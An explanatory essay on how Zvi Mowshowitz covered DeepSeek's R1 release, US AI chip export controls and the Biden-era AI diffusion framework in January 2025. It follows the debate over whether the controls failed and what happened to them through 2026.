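# Zvi Mowshowitz on DeepSeek, chip export controls and Dario Amodei's essay, January 2025

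## The chip rules, the DeepSeek models and the events of January 2025

US export controls on AI chips require sellers to get a government licence before shipping advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries. Officials often refuse licences for China. The controls date from October 2022, and the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs them, has tightened them several times since. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion framework, which extended chip licensing to most of the world. A week later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American models then on sale. In the public quarrel over the controls that month, some commentators took R1 as proof that they had failed, while others wanted them tightened.

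Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional Magic: The Gathering player, sports bettor and trader, covered both events in his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. Every week he publishes a long AI update, quoting other people's reactions to the news, often trimmed, and adding his own verdicts. He works fast and warns readers that he cannot check everything. He cares about the subject because he thinks advanced AI could kill everyone. He told Patrick McKenzie in *Bet on it*, a podcast interview, that he has worried about this since about 2007.

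Dario Amodei, who joined the debate with an essay on 29 January, is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models and competes with DeepSeek. Earlier that month, he had already called for tighter chip rules in a *Wall Street Journal* article written with Matt Pottinger, a national security official in Donald Trump's first term. Mowshowitz discussed the article in *AI #99*, his weekly update of 16 January.

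### Why chips matter to AI

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts little by little as it processes a vast body of text. Each adjustment is simple arithmetic, but training requires so much of it that developers run thousands of specialised chips in parallel. They call this processing power compute. Researchers have found that models improve predictably with more training compute, a pattern they call a scaling law, and the large laboratories plan their spending around it.

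Running a finished model to answer questions, which engineers call inference, also takes chips, often more than training does. Heim and Huang, two policy researchers who wrote about DeepSeek for the newsletter ChinaTalk in late January 2025, said that AI companies typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their compute to serve users. Developers also need chips for trial runs to test ideas and for generating artificial text to train the next model. A company can therefore manage one excellent training run on modest hardware and still lack the chips to offer the model to hundreds of millions of people.

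Better methods lower the compute that a given result requires, but they don't necessarily make chips less important. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, described better algorithms and more compute as complementary in a remark that Mowshowitz quoted in *DeepSeek*, his post of 29 January. A better algorithm improves the performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and more compute improves it further. The developer with the most chips can use the better algorithm too, at least once somebody has published it.

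### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The first controls came on 7 October 2022. In its press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security said they were meant to restrict China's ability both to buy and to make certain high-end chips with military uses. Restricting purchases alone would not achieve much for long if Chinese factories could import the machines to make their own chips.

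The rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded two limits. One was on processing performance, the number of operations the chip carries out per second, and the other was on interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. The H100, then the newest AI chip from the American company Nvidia, exceeded both, so Chinese companies could not legally buy it without a licence throughout this period.

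Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the same chip for the Chinese market with slower links. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its China chips around interconnect speed. Slow links hamper training because the model is spread over many chips that must keep swapping partial results, and a chip does no work while it waits for data. But they held DeepSeek back less than one might expect. Its engineers got round the bandwidth shortage by programming the hardware at a low level, as the computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum explained to Froman (2025) in *DeepSeek*, a collection of comments from the Council on Foreign Relations. Heim and Huang judged that the H800 performed much like the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes.

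The US government closed this gap a year later with a rule announced on 17 October 2023 and effective from 16 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped interconnect bandwidth as a test and restricted any chip that exceeded either of two limits. The first was the old performance threshold, which the H800 exceeded. The second was a new threshold for performance density, which relates a chip's processing performance to its area, so that buyers could not combine many smaller chips that each stayed under the first limit.

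For this reason, Heim and Huang date the real restrictions on AI chips to October 2023, as do Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, a discussion from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The new rule stopped further sales of the H800 but did not affect the chips already in Chinese data centres. According to Winter-Levy, DeepSeek had acquired most of the chips used for its models while the sales were still legal.

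Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which had much less processing power and stayed under the new limits. It is poor for training but good for inference, where a model's weights must be fetched from memory repeatedly to generate an answer, so memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed. In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory such chips use, but the H20 remained on sale there in January 2025. Heim and Huang thought the government should address the H20 because newer AI methods were shifting work from training towards inference.

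Mowshowitz partly blamed Nvidia for this cycle. In *AI #99* he complained that the company had been told several times not to sell advanced chips to China, and that each time it had worked out what it could sell without technically breaking the rules, after which the government tightened them again. He guessed that there would have been less pressure for sweeping new rules if Nvidia had respected the spirit of the old ones. Nvidia was within the law, though, and a published numerical limit tends to encourage manufacturers to build products just below it.

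### What V3 and R1 are

DeepSeek is the AI laboratory of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, as the programmer Simon Willison notes on his weblog. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which it built on top of V3, on 20 January 2025.

V3 is a general model of the kind used in ordinary chatbots. Most of its ability comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text and so picks up grammar, facts and some skill at solving problems. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on H800s. It reported a direct computing cost of less than $6 million, which many people then mistook for the whole cost of R1.

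DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 using reinforcement learning, or training by reward. In outline, the model receives a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a math problem or a program that must pass certain tests. It writes out intermediate steps and then an answer. If the answer is right, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make similar chains of steps more likely, and the process repeats with another problem. Elbaum considered DeepSeek's ability to run this stage without human intervention one of its notable achievements. The result is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced this type of model with o1 in September 2024.

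Rewarding a model for correct answers was not new either. One researcher Mowshowitz quoted had been running such experiments since 2019. He said the reinforcement learning had stayed much the same and attributed DeepSeek's success to better base models. Mowshowitz called that the obvious first explanation. If it is right, the results of reinforcement learning depend on the quality of the base model, which took most of the compute to train.

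Sheehan rated R1 roughly level with o1. Mowshowitz, in his first post on the model, *On DeepSeek’s r1*, rated it slightly below o1 and further behind the models that OpenAI was about to release. He was still impressed, and used it for a large share of his own questions. R1 was remarkable for its price, which was far lower than o1's. Reasoning models use much more compute per answer than ordinary models, so price matters more, and a lower price lets users have the model reason for longer or try more often.

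DeepSeek also made R1 open by publishing its weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it, and no one can take it back. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access. Sheehan remarked that anybody with a laptop could download R1 for free, but the full model takes up about 700 gigabytes, and Mowshowitz put the price of a machine to run it at home at around $6,000. A laptop can run only the smaller models that DeepSeek derived from R1. Mowshowitz reported that about 800,000 good examples of reasoning were enough to turn other models into reasoning models, and with R1 available, anyone could generate such examples without limit.

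### January 2025, day by day

The diffusion framework came out on 13 January, a week before the end of Joe Biden's term. It sorted countries into tiers of access to AI chips, partly to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Mowshowitz first responded on 16 January in *AI #99*, where he wrote that the rule was in effect a proposal to the next president, who could keep, change or drop it.

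On Monday 20 January Trump took office and DeepSeek released R1. Heim and Huang thought that DeepSeek had chosen the day to shake American confidence, and recalled that the Chinese company Huawei had launched a product while the US commerce secretary was visiting China. Their only evidence was the timing, and they noted that test results for a preview of R1 had been public since November. Mowshowitz (2025) reported in *AI #100*, his update for that week, that Trump had repealed Biden's executive order on AI in his first days but left the diffusion framework in place. He also thought it "at least non-crazy" to call R1 the most important event of inauguration day. The same week OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a joint venture to build at least $100 billion of computing infrastructure, and perhaps $500 billion.

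For a week R1 was mostly news for specialists. The technology newsletter Stratechery recorded that this changed over the weekend of 25 and 26 January. By Monday 27 January DeepSeek's app was the most popular free app in Apple's store in the United States and several other countries, according to MacRumors' *Budget AI Model DeepSeek Overtakes ChatGPT on App Store* (2025). American technology shares fell sharply the same day, and Nvidia closed 16.91 per cent down. Aspan (2025), in *US stock markets tumble as investors worry about DeepSeek*, connected the fall in technology shares with fears for Silicon Valley's AI boom.

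The argument for selling Nvidia was that it would sell fewer chips if a leading model needed far fewer than investors had assumed and demand for AI stayed the same. Sheehan, who set out this argument the next day, added that demand might well change, since cheaper AI could lead people to use so much more of it that chip sales rise. Mowshowitz relayed another explanation, that traders now expected harsher US limits on Nvidia's foreign sales. Apple's shares rose by 3.21 per cent, which he thought reasonable because the company needs good models to run on its phones but does not need to have built them. Technology shares recovered part of their losses later in the week, according to Froman. The fall in Nvidia's shares is weak evidence about export controls, since an investor could have sold because they believed the controls no longer mattered or because they expected them to get stricter.

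Mowshowitz published a long collection of reactions that Monday and a second on Wednesday 29 January. In the second, he again asked his readers to calm down about the training cost. He also quoted a message in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised R1, welcomed the competition and promised to bring some releases forward. Mowshowitz paraphrased the promise as "I suppose I'll go faster and take less precautions". For someone with his fears, the prospect of faster, less cautious releases was a worse consequence of R1 than the fall in Nvidia's share price.

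In an essay published the same Wednesday, Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important than before. Mowshowitz published his regular update, *AI #101*, on Thursday 30 January. In it he observed that talk of beating China had suddenly become much more common in Washington than two weeks earlier. So much had been written about DeepSeek by then that he left it out of the update and saved everything on the subject, including the policy responses, for a separate post the next day.

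## The AI diffusion framework and Mowshowitz's qualified support for it

The diffusion framework required export licences worldwide, with exemptions and quotas that depended on how far American officials trusted the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect at once but did not require companies to comply until 15 May. The Trump administration therefore had about four months to decide whether to enforce it.

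### Tiers, caps and trusted companies

Press reports described three tiers of countries. The top tier was the United States and 18 others, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan, Germany and France. The Bureau chose places whose governments had measures to stop chips being diverted to forbidden buyers, and whose firms it expected to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Companies based there needed little more than a one-time certificate. The tier included ten members of the European Union but left out the other seventeen, among them Poland and Portugal.

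The bottom tier was China, Russia and the other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau, all of which stayed under the strict existing rules. The middle tier was everyone else, from India, Israel and Brazil to Yemen. A company belonged to the tier of its ultimate parent. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker that would count as Chinese because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it.

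Each middle-tier country had a cap on the chips it could install from 2025 to 2027. The Bureau would normally approve licences up to the cap and refuse them beyond it. The unit was total processing performance, or TPP, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform 1,978.9 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1,978.9 × 8, or 15,831.2. The national cap, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy of the regulation, was 790,000,000 TPP:

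790,000,000 ÷ 15,831.2 ≈ 49,901 H100s

This is the source of the widely reported figure of 50,000 chips, which also appears in the White House's fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Newer chips score higher, so the cap allows fewer of them. Patel and colleagues calculated that it came to 13,166 of Nvidia's GB300, due in late 2025, and that a single cloud company could use up a country's allowance by investing about $1 billion. A government could double its cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States.

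Small orders did not count towards the cap. Each customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and the White House said the overwhelming majority of orders were below this size.

A company that wanted many more chips could apply to become a validated end user (VEU) and accept security and other conditions in return for a separate, larger allowance. National VEU status covered one country at a time, with an allowance that rose each quarter from the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. Universal status was open only to companies from the top tier and let them build data centres across the middle tier. They could place no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power in countries outside the top tier, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs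 in the United States.

The conditions filled 19 numbered paragraphs. Applicants had to remove Chinese-made advanced chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, vet their staff, and account for their chips twice a year. The rule allowed no windows in the core server areas. Applicants also needed a record of respecting human rights, or a credible plan for doing so.

### Model weights and synthetic data

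Chip limits would achieve less if foreign buyers could obtain finished American models. A model's weights are computer files, so a thief who copies them once can send them anywhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published its weights) if training it had taken 10^26 or more operations. The bureau would normally refuse licences for recipients based outside the top tier. Foreign customers could still use these models over the internet.

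The Bureau used training compute as a stand-in for a model's capability and explained how to count it. In its example, a simple network with N parameters needs 2N operations to process each piece of training data and another 4N to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations. By this formula, training a model with one trillion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments from which language models learn.

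Open-weight models were exempt regardless of size. The Bureau knew of none above the threshold, and judged that for the time being the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to steal them. A strong enough open model from any country, including China, could therefore have raised the threshold for American companies.

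Another clause dealt with synthetic data, training material written by another model. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the generating model's weights were private, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a company trains a private model with 8 × 10^25 operations and has it write most of the training data for a second model, which takes 3 × 10^25. Each is below the threshold, but under this clause the second counts as at least 1.1 × 10^26 and needs a licence. Without the clause, a company could have passed much of a large model's ability to a smaller one and exported the smaller one without a licence.

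In *AI #99*, Mowshowitz wondered whether things could "get weird" if developers came to share a standard synthetic data set. The official text largely resolves this question because it doesn't count the operations used to generate published data. It also requires developers to count fewer operations when the model generating the data is open. A developer who used R1 to write private training examples would have had to count the operations spent writing them, but not those spent training R1.

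### The case for the rule and the complaints

Supporters argued that Chinese buyers had been getting round the earlier controls too easily. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed. Patel and colleagues called the earlier controls "Swiss Cheese". They wrote that traders re-exported restricted Nvidia chips to China and that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, rented computing power abroad from cloud companies. In Malaysia alone they counted about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity planned or under construction, as much as Meta had used to serve all its traffic worldwide in early 2024. That total doesn't measure how much of the capacity would serve Chinese customers, though ByteDance was often the final customer there.

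They thought a worldwide licence would make such re-exports much harder, but that smugglers could still keep each order below 1,700 chips and buy through shell companies, as Huawei had done for other restricted goods, although this would leave more of a paper trail. They thought the policy was justified if AI was about to decide which country leads the world, but shortsighted if AI took longer to matter. They also considered it in effect a gift to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which could easily qualify for universal status while smaller foreign rivals could not.

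Nvidia condemned the rule, claiming that it was "already undercutting U.S. interests" even before it was enforced. Mowshowitz complained in *AI #99* that the company made general arguments about innovation without discussing the rule's mechanisms, so he could not tell how valid its complaints were. He also reported that SemiAnalysis thought the effect on Nvidia was overstated, but this simplifies what Patel and colleagues wrote there. They doubted that total chip shipments would fall much, because builders would move their projects to top-tier countries or leave them to the big American cloud companies. But they still called the medium-term effect on Nvidia large, because it would lose Chinese demand and they did not expect Western demand to make up for it.

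Countries such as India, Brazil, Israel and Mexico had the most obvious grievance, since they had been able to buy chips freely and now faced a cap. Patel and colleagues expected Malaysia and Singapore to lose the most. The think tank CSIS warned in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that middle-tier countries might slowly drift away from American control, and would have a reason to build on open models, which the controls on weights did not cover.

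### Mowshowitz's view and Farrell's five bets

Mowshowitz wrote of the draft rule in *AI #99*, "I will not be reading that," and based his opinion instead on a Bloomberg report by Mackenzie Hawkins and Jenny Leonard, the SemiAnalysis article, and a post by the political scientist Henry Farrell. He supported the aim of keeping advanced chips from China but admitted he did not know how costly the scheme would be or whether it would accomplish much.

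He had two main complaints. One was that the administration had added human-rights standards to a security measure, making it an "everything bagel", his term for a policy loaded with unrelated goals. The conditions only partly support this. Most of the 19 paragraphs concern security, ownership and record-keeping, and the main human-rights clause forbids VEUs from letting their chips support censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive genetic data collection. American officials had cited Chinese surveillance as a reason for the controls since 2022, so the clause was related to the controls' existing aims.

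Mowshowitz also objected that so large a rule had appeared days before the president left office and, he said, had been drafted without consultation. The White House claimed it had engaged with industry, Congress and allies for ten months. Both accounts may be fair, because the administration could have talked to these groups in general terms without showing them a draft. The formal public comment period opened only once the rule was in force.

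Farrell's post, *America's plan to control global AI*, in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, gave Mowshowitz a framework for judging the policy. Farrell argued that it depended on five bets:

- **Scaling.** More compute must keep producing more powerful models, and the best chips must be essential for building them. Farrell thought DeepSeek's V3 was possible evidence against this.
- **AGI.** Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of what people can do, must be close. A short American lead could then become a lasting one, because strong AI would help to build stronger AI. Farrell was confident that it was not close.
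- **Effective controls.** The government must be able to follow the chips. Banks depend on a few central payment systems that officials can watch, but physical goods have no equivalent, and sellers can exploit vague product codes.
- **Organisational capacity.** The Bureau must be able to run a worldwide scheme, though Farrell thought it had too few people and poor information systems.
- **Politics.** Trump must want the policy.

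Mowshowitz accepted all five bets as important but treated them as matters of degree. He argued that more compute would be valuable in almost any future, if only because reasoning models give better answers with more of it. This weakens Farrell's first two doubts, since a country could benefit from extra chips even if scaling slowed or AGI was far off. Mowshowitz treated the third and fourth bets as one question, whether the United States could direct where chips go. He did not know the answer, but he agreed that the Bureau lacked the money to enforce the rule. He set politics aside, reasoning that nothing would happen unless Trump carried out the policy.

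Mowshowitz then added what he considered the good argument against such a regime, which Farrell had left out. The rule might push some countries or companies into working with China, or hurt American allies needlessly. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, speaking on a Lawfare (2025) podcast, described the opposing assumption that the supply chain for advanced chips is so narrow, and takes so much specialised investment and expertise, that other countries would find it very hard to leave. That is a good reply for hardware, at least for a few years, but a weaker one for models, because a country short of American chips could still download a Chinese open-weight model such as R1 and run it on the chips it had.

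### How his forecasts fared

Mowshowitz agreed with SemiAnalysis that Trump would probably keep the rule as an "America first" measure. He also expected Trump to use it to bargain with middle-tier countries that sought promotion or special terms, because Trump "loves nothing more" than imposing a restriction and then undoing it in a deal.

The first prediction failed. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the Bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. Mowshowitz had set aside the bet on politics, but the rule ended for political reasons before anyone could test the other bets or learn whether the caps would have driven countries towards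 China.

His second prediction was more accurate. On a tour of the Gulf that same week, Trump announced agreements that would let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates buy advanced American chips in large quantities. Mowshowitz had described this style of dealing, but Trump's leverage did not come from the diffusion framework. Gulf buyers had already needed licences under the 2023 controls, and the framework would have loosened the rules for small orders, as Patel and colleagues had noted. The framework would have capped chip exports to India and Brazil for the first time, but its rescission removed the restriction those countries would have had to bargain over.

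AGORA lists the rule as defunct, but a copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile, a customs reference site, checked on 26 August 2026 still contained the rule's conditions for VEUs. The Bureau had apparently stopped enforcing the rule without removing all of it from the regulations.

The Trump administration has meanwhile focused on promoting exports. In October 2025 it gave notice in the Federal Register (2025) of the American AI Exports Program, which supports foreign sales of American AI in packages of hardware, models and other components. Under terms published in 2026 and summarised by PolicyRisk, the government presumes that a package has enough US content if at least 51 per cent of its hardware's value is American. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) switched to case-by-case review even for sales of some advanced chips to China.

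## Whether DeepSeek showed that the controls had failed

Most people who argued about the controls in late January 2025 agreed that R1 was a good model. They disagreed about how many chips DeepSeek had needed to build it and how much further the company would have got with more.

### The case against the controls and the case for them

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published one of the fullest criticisms of the controls. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that scarce computing power had forced DeepSeek's engineers to find efficient ways to train models, while American engineers had plenty and so had little reason to use it sparingly. The controls might therefore have sped up Chinese progress while costing American companies sales. Chinese companies could also get around the controls by buying chips on the black market or renting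 them abroad. Brookings thought China would inevitably learn to make leading chips of its own, and would then have both the hardware and the efficient methods.

Chamath Palihapitiya, an American venture capitalist, proposed a narrower change, which was to sell inference chips to China while supplying America's allies as fast as possible. The best argument for this is that the sales would earn revenue and keep Chinese customers dependent on American suppliers, while helping them less with training. Palihapitiya disclosed a conflict of interest. He was an early investor in Groq, which makes inference chips. Mowshowitz replied on 29 January that inference chips can do a fair amount of training work, and that there would be plenty of demand for them elsewhere. Reinforcement learning supports his first point, since much of the work at that stage of training is generating attempted answers, which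 is inference.

Defenders of the controls said it was too early to judge them. Heim and Huang pointed out that Chinese companies were still running data centres they had filled before October 2023, and expected the shortage to hurt when those centres needed upgrading or expanding. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, expected the controls to open a real gap between American and Chinese models in 2025 and 2026. The foundation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) explains that the legal limit on performance stays fixed while new chips improve, so the difference between what American and Chinese companies can buy grows with each generation.

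Both sets of defenders cited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had told an interviewer in 2024, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." Heim and Huang also read him as acknowledging a fourfold disadvantage in compute. But in the words they quote, Liang was describing a gap in technique, which V3 and R1 presumably narrowed. He estimated that less efficient methods doubled the computing power his side needed for a given result, and that less efficient use of data doubled it again. His remark about the embargo is better evidence for the controls, though he wanted more chips and so had some reason to stress the shortage.

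Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, called himself a sceptic of the controls but denied that R1 showed they had failed. Ball (2025) argued in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't* that the method behind o1 was an algorithm, and that no export rule could stop good researchers from discovering it. He had bet that a Chinese laboratory would reproduce o1 within three months. Mowshowitz, who was present when Ball made the bet, gave him credit for it but thought R1 came sooner and was better than people should have expected.

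Ball thought the controls were meant to deny China the computing power to serve AI to millions of people, and that one excellent model was little evidence of whether they were working. This is a good answer to the claim that R1 showed the controls had failed. But it also makes failure harder to show, because a critic would have to measure China's whole supply of computing power, which nobody outside China can do with much precision.

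### What the $5.5 million paid for

The famous training cost comes from DeepSeek's technical paper on V3. DeepSeek counted the hours its H800 chips had worked and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage of training V3 | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
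| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so pretraining took about 54 days. The paper warned that the total left out earlier research and trial runs.

Some commentators suspected that the figure was a lie, but a rough check suggests it is plausible. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula in the diffusion framework, that takes:

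6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Over 2,664,000 chip-hours, this is about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 17 per cent of the H800's theoretical maximum for 8-bit numbers. Engineers routinely reach at least that percentage, so DeepSeek did not need a hidden stock of chips to train V3 in the time it reported.

On 27 January Mowshowitz accepted the figure for the final run but thought the full cost was orders of magnitude higher. Two days later he listed the costs it omitted: assembling the cluster, the engineers, the data, and the computing needed to turn V3 into R1. In a *Nature* article of September 2025, DeepSeek put that last step at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price, about 5 per cent of the figure for V3's final run.

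The other omitted costs were much larger. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted, noted that the V3 paper had 139 technical authors and estimated that DeepSeek cost about $500 million a year to run, or perhaps more than $1 billion. That is at least 90 times the training figure, but it is an outsider's estimate and covers a year of salaries, machines and experiments rather than one successful run. Amodei also distinguished between the two kinds of cost. Mowshowitz was still impressed that DeepSeek could compete on hundreds of millions of dollars a year when American companies were spending tens of billions.

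We can infer little from the low cost of the final training run about how many chips DeepSeek needed in the work leading up to it. Heim and Huang suspected that having many chips at first had let its engineers learn to use few, since efficient methods come from trial and error and each trial takes computing power.

### Which chips DeepSeek had

Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, claimed on CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which no one could legally have sold it without a licence. Elon Musk replied "Obviously". Hammond also said that DeepSeek had trained on H100s. Mowshowitz noted that Wang had given no evidence and thought Wang was wrong, though he trusted Hammond to be sincere. An online commentator insisted that DeepSeek would never lie, but Mowshowitz was equally unconvinced, because the company had a strong motive to understate its costs and hide its methods.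 Until he saw better evidence, he would believe that DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s.

Some of the dispute came from confusing the chips DeepSeek owned with those it used to train one model. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 chips, about 4 per cent of the 50,000 Wang said it had, so both claims could be true. Wang may also have had the right number but the wrong type of chip. Heim and Huang cited reports of a cluster of 50,000 H800s, in addition to 10,000 older A100s. SemiAnalysis estimated on 31 January that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, of which roughly 10,000 were H800s, 10,000 were H100s and the rest were H20s.

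In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither published any proof. In the *Nature* article DeepSeek acknowledged that it owned A100s and used them for early experiments, but again said it had trained R1 on H800s. No public evidence shows that DeepSeek trained V3 or R1 on banned chips.

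In November 2026 Will DePue published more evidence about DeepSeek's later models in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which analyzed weights that Chinese companies had released. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them survive in the finished weights. DePue recovered these traces and searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies matched Blackwell, the Nvidia chip generation that followed Hopper and that the United States does not allow China to buy. The companies' earlier models matched Hopper. DePue confirmed the match for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a physical Blackwell chip.

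The fingerprint is good evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek trained on them, because it identifies the chips that created the starting weights, and other chips could have done the rest of the training. It also does not show where the chips were. The export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens, quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thought the work might have happened in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies could still rent chips that they could not import.

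Smuggling also remains possible. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that American authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Hammond's argument depended on Chinese companies being limited to older chips by 2026. At least some of them apparently had newer Blackwell chips, though no one has published how many.

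### Whether efficiency makes compute less valuable

Heim and Huang distinguished two consequences of a better training method. Under the access effect, a small company can reach a level of ability it previously could not afford. Under the performance effect, a company with many chips uses the same method to build something stronger. If a method cuts the compute needed for a given result to a tenth, a company with 2,000 chips can do what used to take 20,000. A company with 100,000 chips can do what used to take a million, so it still has 50 times as much effective compute as the smaller company.

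This example suggests that efficiency preserves the value of a lead in chips but does not necessarily increase it, which is close to Mowshowitz's view. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon had argued that owning more compute matters "even more" when training takes fewer operations. Mowshowitz doubted the "even more", but agreed that compute would matter a lot in any future with strong AI. He recognised that people could conclude the opposite if they assumed that AI would soon reach a ceiling, after which better methods would only make it cheaper. He thought these people did not believe in AGI and were probably underrating what models could already do.

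RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which Heim wrote with Ashley Lin, disputed the claim that scarcity had made Chinese engineers better. The compute needed for a given result had halved about every eight months for 12 years, a reduction of about 262,000 times, and American companies with plenty of chips had contributed to it. If scarcity produced better AI, startups with little compute would be ahead of the giants. The Foundation for American Innovation agreed that the controls had pushed DeepSeek to economise, but pointed out that nobody would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up 90 per cent of their computing power. Brookings could still be right that DeepSeek learned to economise because chips were scarce, but that wouldn't mean DeepSeek was better off with fewer chips.

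Copying is a more serious problem for defenders of the controls. In his post of 29 January, Mowshowitz discussed an estimate that companies following the leaders need only a tenth of the leaders' compute. He considered DeepSeek a follower in everything except efficiency. If the estimate is right, a tenfold advantage in chips gives the leader a head start that lasts only until followers learn how the leader did it. Mowshowitz thought leading companies could respond by scaling up further or by keeping their best models for internal use.

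In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, a later model, DeepSeek wrote that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that the company planned to use more in future. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that clever methods had made large numbers of chips unnecessary.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

The controls could also backfire by giving Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. Customers who cannot buy from Nvidia must buy from Huawei, which can use the revenue to improve its products. Mowshowitz replied on 27 January that China was already working as hard as it could on its own chips and would not slow down if America sold it more. He also saw every chip sold to China as one America could have used itself.

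Making a good chip takes chipmaking machines as well as money and customers, and the United States restricts those machines too. RAND judged that these restrictions were holding Huawei back. Huawei's Ascend 910B of 2022 was only 1.2 times as fast as the model before it, while the leading companies were tripling performance with each generation. Huawei had also relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which made hundreds of thousands of chip dies for it in breach of the controls.

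The Trump administration later created a partial test by allowing sales of the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100. If access to American chips were enough to make Beijing relax its push for domestic ones, it should have let companies import the H200, but it restricted imports. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University quoted by Technopolis News, thought Beijing would rather build demand for its own industry. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), Chinese chips dominated the home market by August 2026.

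This supports Mowshowitz's prediction that sales would not slow China down. It doesn't disprove the critics' argument about the original controls, because years of American restrictions may be why Beijing no longer wants to depend on Nvidia. A dominant market share also doesn't mean that Chinese chips are as good as Nvidia's, since both governments were keeping Nvidia's out. The Blackwell fingerprints suggest that leading Chinese laboratories still wanted American chips for their best models.

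### Mowshowitz's forecast and the H20 and H200 sales

On 27 January, Mowshowitz was not very worried that Washington would drop the controls. He wrote that the people in charge would know how foolish that was, or someone would tell them. He was certain that Trump would not react to DeepSeek by thinking "I guess we should let them buy our chips", and worried more about a reckless race. Two days later, he wrote that the country was close to making two deadly mistakes, abandoning the controls and entering such a race, and he urged officials not to "remove or weaken" the controls.

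The administration at first tightened the rules, halting sales of the H20 in April 2025, as Heim and Huang had recommended. It reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. Mowshowitz had predicted deals of this kind with middle-tier countries, but he does not seem to have expected one over China.

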